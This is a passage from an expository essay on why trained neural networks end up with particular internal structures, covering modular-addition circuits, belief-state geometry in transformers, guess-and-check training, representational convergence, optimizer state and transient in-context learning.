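The first term on the right contains the sum. If w is a wave with phase θ_u + θ_v, multiplying by it gives half of cos(ω(a + b − c)), which is the score we want, plus unwanted terms that depend on the phases. A group of neurons with the same frequency and suitably different phases can cancel the unwanted terms.

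### Deriving the circuit from the margin

Morwani and colleagues derived these waves by asking which weights give the widest margin. When there are several possible answers, the margin on one example is the right answer's score minus the highest score of any wrong answer. The network's margin is again the smallest over all p² examples, for weights of a fixed total size. Colin Wei and colleagues had shown that the link between a vanishing weight penalty and the widest margin also holds for networks like this one, so the derivation describes the best solution under the objective, not the steps that lead to it.

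The result depends on how one measures the size of the weights. Morwani and colleagues cubed the length of each neuron's list of weights and added up the cubes. The cube root of this total is the L2,3 norm. A neuron's output grows at the same rate as its cubed length, since doubling all its weights multiplies both by eight. Merging two neurons or splitting one therefore gives no advantage.

The usual penalty adds up squared lengths instead. One neuron with a penalty of 1 would produce an output of 1, while two similar neurons with a penalty of one half each would together produce only 0.71. That favours concentrating the output in few neurons, but the proof depends on being able to spread it across more. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the cubed penalty as non-standard.

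The proof begins with an easier problem, which replaces the highest wrong score with the average wrong score and the worst example with the average example. Neither change can lower the margin, so the easier problem's answer is an upper limit on the original problem's answer. The easier quantity is also a sum over neurons, so we can find the best neuron without considering the others.

For a single neuron, this average margin is a constant times a sum over frequencies. Each frequency contributes the product of its strengths in u, v and w. If s_k is the share of the neuron's squared length at frequency k, the best it can do is proportional to

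s_1^(3/2) + s_2^(3/2) + …

A neuron with everything at one frequency gets 1, while one split evenly between two frequencies gets 2 × 0.5^(3/2), or 0.71, so the best neurons use one frequency each.

Finally, Morwani and colleagues built a network from such neurons in which all the wrong answers tie and every example has the same margin. The average case is then also the worst case, so the network reaches the upper limit. Any other network with the widest margin must have the same properties. The table above shows why the wrong answers tie only if the network uses every frequency. With frequency 1 alone, the wrong answers 0 and 2 score higher than 3 and 4, and adding frequency 2 makes all four scores equal.

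The theorem says that with at least 4(p − 1) neurons, the widest margin is

√(2/27) / (√p × (p − 1))

In any network that reaches it, each neuron's weights u, v and w are waves of a single frequency whose phases satisfy θ_u + θ_v = θ_w. Each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies appears in at least one of the network's neurons.

Morwani and colleagues then trained networks with 500 neurons on a 71-hour clock. With squaring neurons and the cubed penalty, the margin approached the predicted maximum, almost every neuron settled on one frequency, and all the frequencies appeared. They also trained a network with ReLU neurons and the usual penalty, which the theorem doesn't cover. Its neurons had about 90 percent of their strength at one frequency, and they were spread almost evenly over the frequencies. So the theorem is a good guide somewhat beyond its assumptions. To reach the predicted margin, though,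 they had to double the step size ten times during training, from 0.05 to 51.2, because the gradient becomes tiny near the end.

The circle is compatible with neural collapse if a network uses all the frequencies equally. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) points out that a single circle takes up two dimensions, while the simplex for p answers needs p − 1. But each frequency adds a circle, so all (p − 1)/2 frequencies together fill p − 1 dimensions. Averaging the two columns of scores in the table gives 1 for the right answer and −0.25 for the others, and −0.25 is exactly the cosine between corners of a five-cornered simplex. Only networks that leave out some frequencies, or use them unequally, depart from the simplex.

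### A lookup table that also works

Morwani and colleagues' alternative weights do the task without sparse waves by storing the whole addition table, with two neurons for each pair of numbers. For the pair (2, 4), one neuron computes ¼([first number is 2] + [second number is 4])², where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. The other subtracts ¼([first number is 2] − [second number is 4])². If both brackets are 1, the result is 1 − 0 = 1. If only one is, the result is ¼ − ¼ = 0. Together, the two neurons therefore add to the score of answer 1 only when the input is (2, 4).

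A network can act as a lookup table for any set of answers, even random ones. Each of its weight vectors has a single nonzero entry, so the vector's strength is spread evenly over all the frequencies. Morwani and colleagues say that training doesn't reach such solutions because these solutions have a lower margin. For p = 71, the best-scaled lookup table has a margin of about 0.00008, while the widest possible margin for a network of the same total size is about 0.00046.

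That is a sixfold difference, but their experiment doesn't show that it matters. The lookup table needs 2p² neurons, which is 10,082 for a 71-hour clock. Their networks had 500, too few to hold the lookup table whatever its margin was. A better test would train networks wide enough to hold both solutions, though it would still leave open whether some other dense solution could fit in fewer neurons.

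### What the optimum leaves open

The theorem doesn't determine which neuron has which frequency. It also leaves the phases partly free, because a neuron can shift θ_u by any angle if θ_w shifts with it and the unwanted terms still cancel across the group.

If a network uses only a few frequencies, as Nanda and colleagues' transformer did, the complete addition table can't explain which ones. If we relabel every number n on the five-hour clock as 2n, the sum 1 + 2 = 3 becomes 2 + 4 = 1, which is correct, and every other sum stays correct too. But the relabelling turns waves of frequency 1 into waves of frequency 2. The two frequencies therefore score equally on the objective when each number has its own input slot. The same argument works for any two frequencies on a clock with a prime number of hours.

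The objective can still explain why more frequencies are better. He and colleagues compared networks constructed to add modulo 23, each with 128 neurons of equal strength. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.03 with four, 3 × 10⁻⁸ with eight, and less than 10⁻¹⁴ with all 11. But a network with four frequencies is already fairly accurate, so we shouldn't expect every trained network to have all 11.

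### Clocks and pizzas

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) argued that networks with different designs learn different algorithms for this task. The clock algorithm multiplies waves to find the angle for a + b, as described above. The pizza algorithm averages the points for a and b on the circle. On a five-hour clock, the pairs (1, 1), (0, 2) and (3, 4) all add up to 2, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre, like a cut through a pizza. The network can read the answer from which line the midpoint falls on.

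The pizza algorithm is weak when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. Its distance from the centre is |cos(ω(a − b)/2)|, which in the example is 1 for (1, 1), 0.81 for (3, 4) and 0.31 for (0, 2). A network can compensate by using other frequencies, which put the same numbers in different places.

He and colleagues found a related weakness in a network that uses the same input weights for both numbers. Even with all the frequencies present and the phases perfectly balanced, the scores have extra peaks at 2a and 2b. For an ideal version with squaring neurons, the score of c is proportional to

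−1 + (p/2)[c = a + b] + (p/4)([c = 2a] + [c = 2b])

where the equalities are on the clock. For 2 + 4 on the five-hour clock, this gives 1.5 for the right answer, 0.25 for 3 and 4, and −1 for 0 and 2. Morwani and colleagues' best network has no such peaks, because its separate weights for the two inputs let the neurons cancel the terms that depend on a − b. The architecture therefore explains the peaks, since the task is the same in both cases.

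Later work disputes the division into clocks and pizzas. Zhong and colleagues linked the two to different designs of attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each position draws on the others. Training could adjust the attention in one design, while the other gave every position equal weight. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) report in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that both designs implement the same algorithm. Across hundreds of circuits, they studied all the neurons belonging to each representation as a group and found that the groups had equivalent shapes in both designs.

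*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes what the clock and pizza networks could have in common. On a 12-hour clock, the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4 are enough to identify a number. For example, 7 is the only hour that leaves remainders of 1 and 3. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that we can add two numbers by adding their remainders separately. A 59-hour clock can't be divided this way because 59 is prime, but a wave of frequency 15 repeats about every 3.93 hours, so a neuron that responds strongly to one number also responds strongly to the numbers four hours away. Each group of neurons gives a rough remainder, and several groups together identify the answer. Neurons from a clock network and a pizza network both fit this description, though they differ in detail.

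Whether there are one or two algorithms depends partly on how closely we look. We need to know how the neurons in that network combine the two inputs if we want to explain why some pairs of numbers get weaker scores than others, but not if we want to explain why groups of neurons form circles in both designs. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the choice of attention explains much less about the circuit than Zhong and colleagues thought.

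### The order in which frequencies appear

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) derives the order in which a network learns its frequencies. The derivation requires following the dynamics of training. It covers networks with one hidden layer and very small initial weights, trained with a squared-error loss.

A neuron with tiny weights barely affects the output, but its weights still change. Their direction changes much faster than their size, so the neuron first turns towards whatever would best reduce the remaining error. Kunin and colleagues call such a neuron dormant, and call the match between its output and the remaining error its utility. Eventually one dormant neuron grows large enough to affect the output. The active neurons then adjust until they can't reduce the loss further. This changes the remaining error, and the other dormant neurons turn towards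 what is left. The loss therefore falls in steps, with long flat stretches between them.

For modular addition, the network received the numbers a and b as two copies of a list x of p values, one shifted by a places and the other by b. It had to produce x shifted by a + b places. The list x can be broken into waves of different frequencies, and the highest utility a neuron can reach by matching a frequency is proportional to the cube of that frequency's strength in x. If one frequency is stronger than all the others, the utility peaks only at that frequency, so a dormant neuron will turn towards it from almost any starting direction, given enough time. Once the network has learned that frequency, the next strongest takes its place.

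Kunin and colleagues tested this with p = 20 and a list x made of three waves, with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. According to their formula, the loss starts at 6.56 and falls to 1.56, then 0.31, then zero as the network learns each wave. They proved that six neurons are enough to learn one frequency as well as possible, and a network with 18 neurons learned the three waves in the predicted order.

This explains the order without tracing any particular network's weights, and it implies that a different x would change the order. But it gives no order in the case Morwani and colleagues studied, where each number has its own input slot. In that case x is a 1 followed by zeros, so all its frequencies are equally strong. Kunin and colleagues also proved only for a simpler kind of network that their step-by-step account becomes exact as the starting weights shrink to zero. For modular addition, they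 assumed that a whole group of neurons becomes active at once. Their method covers only networks with one hidden layer.

### Which frequency a neuron gets

When the frequencies are equally strong in the input, the starting weights decide between them. He and colleagues worked out how. Their network uses the same weights for both inputs, and at the start each neuron's random weights are a mixture of all the frequencies. Let α be the size of a frequency in the neuron's input weights and β its size in the output weights. Let D be its misalignment, which is twice the input phase minus the output phase. While the weights are small, the neurons hardly affect each other, and neither do the frequencies within a neuron. With squaring neurons, each frequency approximately follows

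dα/dt = 2pαβ cos(D)

dβ/dt = pα² cos(D)

dD/dt = −p(4β − α²/β) sin(D)

A frequency grows fastest when D is near zero, and the third equation usually moves D towards zero. Growth also speeds up as the frequency gets larger, which turns a small lead into a large one. Suppose two frequencies in the same neuron both have D = 0 and α = √2 × β. Each then grows according to

β(t) = β(0)/(1 − 2pβ(0)t)

If one starts at 1.1 and the other at 1.0 in some small unit, the first is only 10 percent larger. By the time it reaches 110, the second has reached only 10, so the first is 11 times as large.

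He and colleagues compare this to a lottery in which each frequency's ticket is its starting size and misalignment. They proved that if all the frequencies in a neuron start at the same size, the one with the smallest misalignment will very probably dominate. When they trained a network with 512 ReLU neurons to add on a 23-hour clock, each neuron ended with essentially one frequency, and its output phase was twice its input phase, as the equations predict.

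The equations also connect training to Morwani and colleagues' derivation. Their proof starts with the average margin because it is easier to work with, and gradient descent also increases this quantity early in training. When the scores are close to zero, lowering the cross-entropy is approximately the same as raising the average margin.

The starting weights therefore explain why a particular neuron has frequency 3 rather than 8, but not why all 11 frequencies appeared in the network of 512 neurons. If each neuron were equally likely to end with any of the 11, independently of the others, the chance of missing even one would be practically zero. In a network of only 20 neurons, though, one or two frequencies would typically be missing, and which ones would depend on the starting weights. So the width of the network partly determines how much the starting weights affect which frequencies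 appear.

The weight penalty also matters when the network sees only part of the addition table. He and colleagues trained a network on three quarters of the table with a strong penalty. The network first got all its training examples right. It also got their mirror images right, because it adds the two inputs before doing anything else and so treats 2 + 4 and 4 + 2 identically. It failed on the other examples. At that stage each neuron had a leading frequency mixed with remnants of others. The penalty then removed the remnants, and the network became accurate on examples it hadn't seen.

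The table puts these results together.

| Feature of the circuit | What explains it | How |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer scores highest | Task | Every network with a low loss does this |
| The weights are sparse waves | Task, penalty and architecture | Waves give a wide margin, and a narrow network can't hold a full lookup table |
| Each neuron has one frequency | Architecture, with the penalty or small starting weights | A squaring neuron gets more from one frequency than from a mixture |
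| All frequencies are present | Task, penalty and width | Together they make the wrong answers tie, and in a wide network each wins somewhere |
| Extra peaks at 2a and 2b | Architecture | Both inputs share the same weights |
| The order of the frequencies | Input encoding, with small starting weights | Stronger frequencies are more useful to a dormant neuron |
| Which frequency a given neuron has | Starting weights | Early leads grow |
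| Clock or pizza | Architecture, if they really differ | The form of attention may affect how neurons combine the inputs |

The optimizer has no row of its own, though most of these results assume gradient descent or something close to it.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

The second structure comes from predicting a sequence of symbols. Suppose a machine has three hidden states, A, B and C. At each step it prints the letter of its current state with probability 0.8 and each of the other two letters with probability 0.1. It then stays in the same state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. A predictor receives only the letters.

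The best possible predictor has to use the probabilities of the three states given the letters so far. Researchers call this distribution a belief state, though the term doesn't imply that anything has beliefs. Before the first letter, each state has probability 1/3. If the machine prints "a", Bayes's rule changes the probabilities to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Allowing for the machine's possible move to another state then makes them 0.73, 0.135 and 0.135. If it next prints "b", we multiply these by 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 and rescale them to add up to 1, which gives 0.38, 0.56 and 0.07. Allowing for another possible move makes them 0.37, 0.52 and 0.11.

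Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, with one corner for each state. The letters "ab" lead to a point nearer to corner B than to corner A, and "ba" leads to its mirror image. Each new letter maps the whole triangle into a smaller region of itself, so plotting the points for all possible sequences can produce a pattern that contains smaller, distorted copies of itself. For some machines this pattern is a fractal.

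One can calculate the pattern from the machine alone, before training any network. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Adam Shai and colleagues did this for several simple machines and then trained transformers to predict the next symbol. The residual stream is the list of numbers at each position that every layer of a transformer reads and adds to. Shai and colleagues found a linear map from these numbers to the belief states that reproduced the predicted pattern, even when the pattern was a fractal. Such a map can only stretch, rotate, shift or flatten.

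In the example, the probability that the next letter is "a" equals 0.1 plus 0.7 times the probability of state A, and the same holds for the other letters. The correct next-letter probabilities therefore determine the belief state, so a network that predicts perfectly must contain it in some form. This argument uses only the data and the loss. The starting weights and the optimizer matter only in that training has to bring the loss close to its minimum.

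### What the belief-state argument leaves free

The argument determines what information a network needs but not how the network stores it. A transformer's output layer produces scores that correspond to logarithms of probabilities, so the network has to supply these logarithms to predict well. Raising a probability from 0.1 to 0.2 changes its logarithm by 0.69, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 changes it by only 0.13. A shape that is flat when we plot probabilities is therefore curved when we plot their logarithms. The network could predict well without storing the belief state in a form that a linear map can recover, so researchers learned something from the linear fit that they had not learned from the loss alone.

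The fit also doesn't determine how the triangle is rotated or stretched inside the network, or which suitable directions in the residual stream it occupies. Morwani and colleagues derived the form of each neuron's weights, but the belief-state argument doesn't derive any weights.

The argument also doesn't determine which layer the belief state should appear in. Consider a sequence made of groups of three digits, where the first two are random and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The first digit doesn't help the network predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third. A transformer can look back at the first digit when predicting the third, so it doesn't have to keep that digit in its final layer. Shai and colleagues trained transformers on a process of this kind and found the belief-state pattern spread over several layers.

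We also have some freedom in choosing the hidden machine. We could split state A into two states that behave identically without changing the probability of any sequence of letters. A belief state would then have four probabilities instead of three, but the network's training data would be the same. Representing a distinction that makes no difference to the letters can't lower the loss, so a prediction about the network should start from a description of the machine without duplicate states.

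Finally, the argument doesn't explain how the network computes the belief state. We updated it one letter at a time, but a transformer processes all the positions in parallel and has only a fixed number of layers. In *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues changed the equations for optimal prediction to fit what attention can compute. The changed equations predicted how much each position attends to earlier ones, and also the patterns in the middle of the network, which differ from the exact belief states. They needed the architecture as well as the task to derive those intermediate steps.

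## How much training history shows in the finished network

Nobody can tell from one finished network whether training it differently would have produced the same circuit. To find out, researchers change the training, for example by replacing gradient descent or reordering the early training data, and compare the resulting networks. Some compare only the networks' answers, which is a weaker test than comparing their circuits because different circuits can give the same answers.

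### Networks found by guessing

*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) removes the training trajectory entirely, using a method called guess-and-check. A computer draws all of a network's weights at random and repeats the draw until the network classifies every training example correctly.

The guessed networks used LeNet, a small image-recognition design with more than 10,000 weights, and had to distinguish two kinds of image given only 2 to 32 training examples. Such a network can get every training example right and all 10,000 test images wrong, according to the slides for a talk on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*. Yet the guessed networks did about as well on new images as networks trained by gradient descent. To explain this, Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which is that among the weight settings that fit the training data,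 those that also work on new data take up far more of the space of possible weights than those that don't.

The training sets had to be tiny because guessing is slow. A network that labels images at random gets all 16 examples right once in 65,536 tries, and all 32 right once in 4.3 billion.

According to the slides, Chiang and colleagues compared guessed and trained networks only when their losses were similar, after rescaling the weights. Without that restriction, the trained networks would have done much better, because guessing mostly finds networks with a higher loss.

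Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the match also depended on a poor choice of initial weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn unusually large initial weights, between −1 and 1. Large weights produce large scores, so the loss is close to zero by the time the network gets every example right, and gradient descent almost stops. With these weights and 16 examples of the digits 0 and 7, trained networks got 83.6 percent of new images right and guessed ones 82.8 percent. When Peleg and Hein used standard initial weights, the trained networks reached 96.3 percent. The guessed networks' accuracy hardly changed, because in this design multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number doesn't affect which class gets the higher score.

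This is good evidence that gradient descent matters, but much weaker evidence that the route it takes matters. Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from networks found by guess-and-check. Nearly all of these networks improved, and they ended with about the same accuracy and loss as networks trained from a standard initialization. To explain that accuracy, we would need to cite the optimizer and the scale of the initial weights, but probably not each network's exact starting weights.

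Peleg and Hein also varied network size. Making the networks wider improved the trained ones and left the guessed ones about the same. Making them deeper always hurt the guessed networks, while the trained ones got worse or stayed level. They concluded that the benefit of width comes from the optimizer and the harm from depth comes from the architecture, at least with so few examples. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies a simpler problem, in which a network of multiplied matrices has to recover an unknown matrix. There, guess-and-check provably gets worse with width and better with depth. The two results differ on depth, so whether guessing is a fair substitute for training seems to depend on the task and the architecture.

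### Why a random fit can generalize

It may seem strange that guessing works at all. Suppose each weight can take one of q values, and a network computes the right function whenever k of its weights have particular values, whatever the rest are. A random network then computes that function with probability at least 1/q^k. A network that is wrong on a share ε of new cases, on the other hand, fits n random training examples with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is at most exp(−εn). Of the random networks that fit all the examples, the share with an error rate of ε or more is therefore on average no larger than

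q^k × exp(−εn)

This becomes tiny once εn is well above k × ln(q), even if the network has vastly more than k weights.

To estimate k, suppose the right function needs only w neurons in each of D layers, and each layer has W neurons. The useful neurons must take no input from the spare ones, which fixes about wWD weights, but the spare neurons' own weights can be anything. With 10 useful neurons in each of five layers of 1,000, k is about 50,000, while the network has about four million weights. If each weight has 16 possible values, about 1.4 million examples are enough to make an error rate above 10 percent unlikely.

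Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extend this argument to weights that vary continuously. Any exact value then has probability zero, so they had to prove that the weights could all vary a little without changing the outputs much. If a network of width w and depth d explains the data, the error rate of a random larger network that fits n examples is at most about

wdWD/n

leaving out constants and logarithms. They also allow for wrong labels in the training data. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, they can make the limit about Wε with enough data and depth. For a width of 1,000 and 1 percent wrong labels, that comes to 10, which is no limit on an error rate.

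These theorems explain how a network could generalize without help from its optimizer. But they give upper limits, so they don't show that random networks do as well as trained ones. They also concern only the networks' outputs.

### How often training finds each function

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared training with random sampling more directly, by asking how often each method finds a particular function, meaning a particular set of labels for the test images. In each experiment they typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks, each from new random weights, and counted how often each set of labels came up. This frequency measures the size of the function's basin of attraction.

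Mingard and colleagues then estimated how often random sampling would find the same function among networks that fit the training data. Drawing random networks until some fit the data would have been far too slow, so they used a Gaussian process, which describes random networks exactly only when the layers are infinitely wide. The two sets of probabilities agreed closely for several architectures and optimizers, on data that included handwritten digits and film reviews. They concluded that the architecture's bias towards simple functions, not gradient descent, is the main reason networks generalize, though they accepted that the choice of optimizer and its settings has smaller effects.

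Despite this agreement, training and random sampling can differ in ways that matter in practice. The probabilities of different functions range over hundreds of orders of magnitude, so a tenfold disagreement about one function would barely affect the overall correlation. For example, the correlation could still be excellent if random sampling found the most accurate function half the time and training found it only one time in twenty. Peleg and Hein also object that real networks aren't infinitely wide, and they found that the gap between trained and randomly sampled networks grows with width.

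Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that a circuit is independent of its history, because Mingard and colleagues count two networks as the same if they give the same labels to the test images. So the two small networks that computed "exactly one switch is on" with different neurons would count as one function. The method measures the basin of a whole set of circuits, and we'd need to divide that basin to explain why a network has one of those circuits rather than another.

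### Do large models converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared networks' internal representations and argued that as models improve, they represent the similarities between things in increasingly similar ways, even when one model learned from images and another from text. For example, if one model represents two photographs as similar, another model tends to do so too. They suggested that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of the world. Simon and colleagues also list common representations among the universal phenomena of deep learning, and compare them to the critical behaviour of magnets.

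Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, make a related claim about image networks and the visual system of monkeys, which share representations although their histories have almost nothing in common. They argue that both have to compress their input in a way that keeps working when conditions change. They also describe a strong rival explanation, that the networks and the brains deal with similar images and tasks and have somewhat similar architectures. That explanation would weaken their theory, but it wouldn't make history any more important, because if the data, the task and the architecture are enough to produce the shared representation, history made little difference to it.

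How far models have converged depends on how one measures similarity. A common measure is linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA. For each network, one makes a table of how similarly it represents every pair of images, and CKA measures how alike the two tables are:

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

K_ij is the dot product of the first network's feature vectors for images i and j, after subtracting the average vector, and L_ij is the same for the second network. CKA is 1 when the representations differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale, so relabelling the neurons has no effect. Unrelated representations still have a CKA above zero. If each network has p random features and we use n images, it is about p/(p + n). With 1,000 images, this is 0.09 for 100 features and 0.5 for 1,000. Wider networks can therefore look more alike without having converged. Huh and colleagues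 mainly used a different measure, which counts how many of an image's nearest neighbours are the same in both networks and doesn't have this fault.

A bigger problem for the question of history is that large models are trained in rather similar ways. Most start from small random weights and receive their data in a well-shuffled order. Even if they all reach the same result, a very different data order could have led to a different one.

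### Different beginnings, then the same training

Mutlu (2026) tested the effect of training order in a September preprint, *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*. Each experiment used two small image networks with identical starting weights. One learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, with ten passes through the data in each phase, and the other learned the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same order. This comes close to the strict test of path dependence, because the networks' training differs only in the order of the first two phases.

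Mutlu counted a pair as matched once both networks got at least 97 percent of test images right and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Of 20 pairs, 16 matched within 10,000 steps of shared training. Mutlu then measured how far apart the two networks' representations were by averaging the CKA of two layers near the end of the network and subtracting the average from 1, so a score of zero means perfect agreement. The matched pairs averaged 0.139 (95 percent confidence interval 0.127 to 0.153).

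More shared training didn't remove the difference. In five new pairs, the score was 0.153 after 10,000 steps and 0.190 after 50,000. With so few pairs, the rise could be due to chance, and Mutlu claims only that the difference did not shrink towards zero.

| Experiment | Pairs | Difference in representation | Images on which the two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed digit groups, when matched | 16 | 0.139 | 3.1% |
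| Reversed digit groups, 10,000 shared steps | 20 | 0.153 | 2.7% |
| Reversed digit groups, 50,000 shared steps | 5 | 0.190 | 2.9% |
| Upright and rotated digits, when matched | 5 | 0.162 | 3.2% |
| ReLU, smaller step size, 50,000 shared steps | 5 | 0.155 | 2.6% |
| LeakyReLU, smaller step size, 50,000 shared steps | 5 | 0.115 | 1.4% |

In the main experiment, each early phase used only half of the labels, so the difference might have come from learning the labels separately. To check this, Mutlu trained networks on all ten digits upright and then rotated by 90 degrees, or in the reverse order, and the difference persisted.

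Mutlu also tested whether one training order had made the networks lose useful information. Mutlu froze the networks and trained a new output layer on each one's features. With 500 examples per digit, the new layers were about equally accurate. With 50, the layers trained on networks that had learned 0 to 4 first were about 0.6 percentage points more accurate. Both groups of networks therefore contained the information, but it was slightly easier to learn from a few examples in those that started with 0 to 4.

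The last two rows of the table concern a possible mechanism. When a ReLU neuron's total input is negative, its incoming weights receive no gradient. If early training leaves a neuron negative on every image, the neuron is "dead", and later training can't directly change its incoming weights. LeakyReLU multiplies negative totals by 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero, so the weights still receive a small gradient. LeakyReLU scored lower than ReLU in all five pairs after 50,000 steps, but not after 10,000. Five pairs are too few to be confident about the size of this effect, and the difference was not statistically significant on the usual tests (p = 0.097 and p = 0.063). LeakyReLU also changes the whole course of training, so dead neurons may not be the reason for the lower scores.

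The two representations were mostly alike. They scored 0.139, whereas unrelated random features in layers of these sizes would score about 0.95 on the 2,000 images that Mutlu used. The experiments also don't compare networks that learn the digit groups in the same order but see the images within each group in a different order. If two such networks ended up just as far apart, the difference would come from any small disturbance early in training, rather than from the order of the tasks in particular.

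The networks' behaviour converged less than the preprint's title suggests. Two networks can classify an image differently only if at least one of them is wrong. After 10,000 shared steps, their error rates were about 1.4 and 1.5 percent, so they could differ on at most 2.9 percent of the images, and they differed on 2.7 percent. If both figures come from the same images, the networks had similar error rates but rarely misclassified the same image.

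Mutlu also used no penalty on large weights, which is a simple reason to expect a lasting difference in this experiment. In the earlier two-weight network, the starting difference between the weights lasts forever without a penalty. A penalty of strength 0.0005, with Mutlu's step size and 50,000 steps, would cut that difference to about 8 percent of its starting value. Real networks are more complicated, but repeating the experiment with a penalty would test whether the effects of history survive when the objective ranks the solutions. Mutlu acknowledges other limits, including the single dataset of handwritten digits, the small network and the finite training time. The result may not carry over to large modern networks.

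### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) reports a more dramatic difference. The paper uses networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. The site produced mutated versions of those pictures, and other visitors could carry on from there. Each picture comes from a small network that takes a position on the canvas and outputs the colour there. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train other networks to draw the same pictures, including one of a skull.

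Because the input is a position, one can draw each neuron's output as an image. The bred network had recognizable parts, and changing a single weight could alter the skull in a sensible way, such as opening its mouth. Similar changes to the trained network mostly distorted the image. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internal organization "fractured" and "entangled", and suspect that large models have the same fault.

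This is excellent evidence that an output doesn't determine the circuit behind it. It is weaker evidence of path dependence, because the two searches differed in more than their paths. Picbreeder's visitors weren't trying to draw a skull, and they chose among mutated images by taste, whereas the other network was trained by gradient descent to match a target image. The search method or the standard of success could therefore explain the result. A cleaner experiment would use gradient descent to train one network on each of the skull's ancestors in turn and another directly on the skull, then finish both with identical training.

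### What the optimizer carries over

Part of a network's training history can also be stored outside its weights, in the optimizer. For each weight, the Adam optimizer keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares. It divides each step by the square root of the average square, so if that average is a quarter as large, the step is twice as large. Two networks that perform equally well could therefore respond differently to further training if their optimizers hold different averages.

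In the October 2026 preprint *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation*, Takahashi shows this happening in very small networks. Each network had to compress two noisy signals into two numbers and then reconstruct both. Takahashi made some networks favour one signal by giving it less noise, and others by penalising errors on it more heavily. The two groups reached nearly the same average accuracy on each signal.

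Takahashi then gave both groups ten steps of training that favoured the other signal. Of the networks that had received a cleaner signal, 67.5 percent switched to representing the other signal more accurately, while none in the second group did. Swapping the averages of squared gradients between the groups, without changing the weights, reversed which group changed more. Swapping the other averages had almost no effect, and clearing all the averages nearly removed the difference between the groups.

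The two signals had been pushing the first group's weights in opposite directions. If one signal contributes a gradient of 5 to a weight and the other contributes −4, Adam's running average includes only the square of their sum, which is 1. When the balance between the signals changes, the gradient may grow to several times its old size while Adam is still dividing by a number suited to small gradients, so the first steps are unusually large.

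The effect had faded after 500 steps of the new training, and the two groups favoured the signals about equally. Some differences emerged around the 50th step even when Takahashi had cleared Adam's averages, so the weights must have carried part of the history too. The networks had only a few hundred weights, and a version of the experiment that used real temperature and humidity readings failed to match the groups beforehand. Takahashi states that AI systems did most of the experimental design, coding and analysis.

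Someone explaining a finished network can easily deal with this kind of history, because the averages matter only if training continues. Predicting how the network will respond to further training may take more than the weights, but anyone who has saved the averages doesn't need to know how they came about.

### A circuit that appears and then fades

A network can also contain a circuit simply because its training stopped when it did. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) give an example in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. In-context learning means using examples in the input to work out an answer, without changing the weights. Their transformers received a series of labelled images followed by one without a label. A network could succeed on the training data either by looking back for a similar image and copying its label, or by storing the right label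 for each kind of image in its weights.

A network can label images by using labels in its input (in-context learning) or by recalling labels it has stored. Giving the images new labels in the input distinguishes the two strategies, since only a network that uses those labels can then answer correctly. In-context learning appeared first, then faded as the networks came to rely on stored labels. The training loss kept falling throughout, so the designers couldn't have detected the change from the loss. A penalty on large weights seemed to make in-context learning last longer. The data were synthetic, and the result doesn't show that in-context learning fades in large language models.

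The best solution under the objective can't explain the working circuit in such a network halfway through training, just as the best possible fitness can't explain the fitness of bacteria that are still adapting. The explanation has to include how long the network has trained and why the copying strategy develops first.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) do this with much less than the full history in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They trained transformers on sequences from a limited set of tasks, such as tosses from a fixed collection of biased coins. One strategy for predicting the next toss is to memorize the coins and work out which of them produced the sequence. The other is to start by treating every possible bias as equally likely. If the collection has only two coins, which land heads 20 percent and 90 percent of the time, then after a single head the probability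 of another is 0.77 under the memorizing strategy and 2/3 under the general one.

Memorizing fits the training data better but is more complex. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that how much the network favors memorizing depends on both, and that a better fit counts for more as the network sees more data. Suppose that memorizing lowers the loss by 0.001 on each sequence and its extra complexity counts as 100 on the same scale. In a simplified version of their model, the network switches to memorizing after 100/0.001 = 100,000 sequences. If doubling the number of coins halves the advantage and doubles the complexity, the network switches after 200/0.0005 = 400,000 sequences. Their transformers did take disproportionately longer to switch when there were more tasks.

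After fitting a few constants, Wurgaft and colleagues predicted the transformers' outputs throughout training very accurately without using the weights. Their account explains a sequence of strategies without tracing any network's trajectory, but it still requires the amount of training as an input and doesn't describe the circuits that carry out either strategy.

### Saphra's case for studying origins

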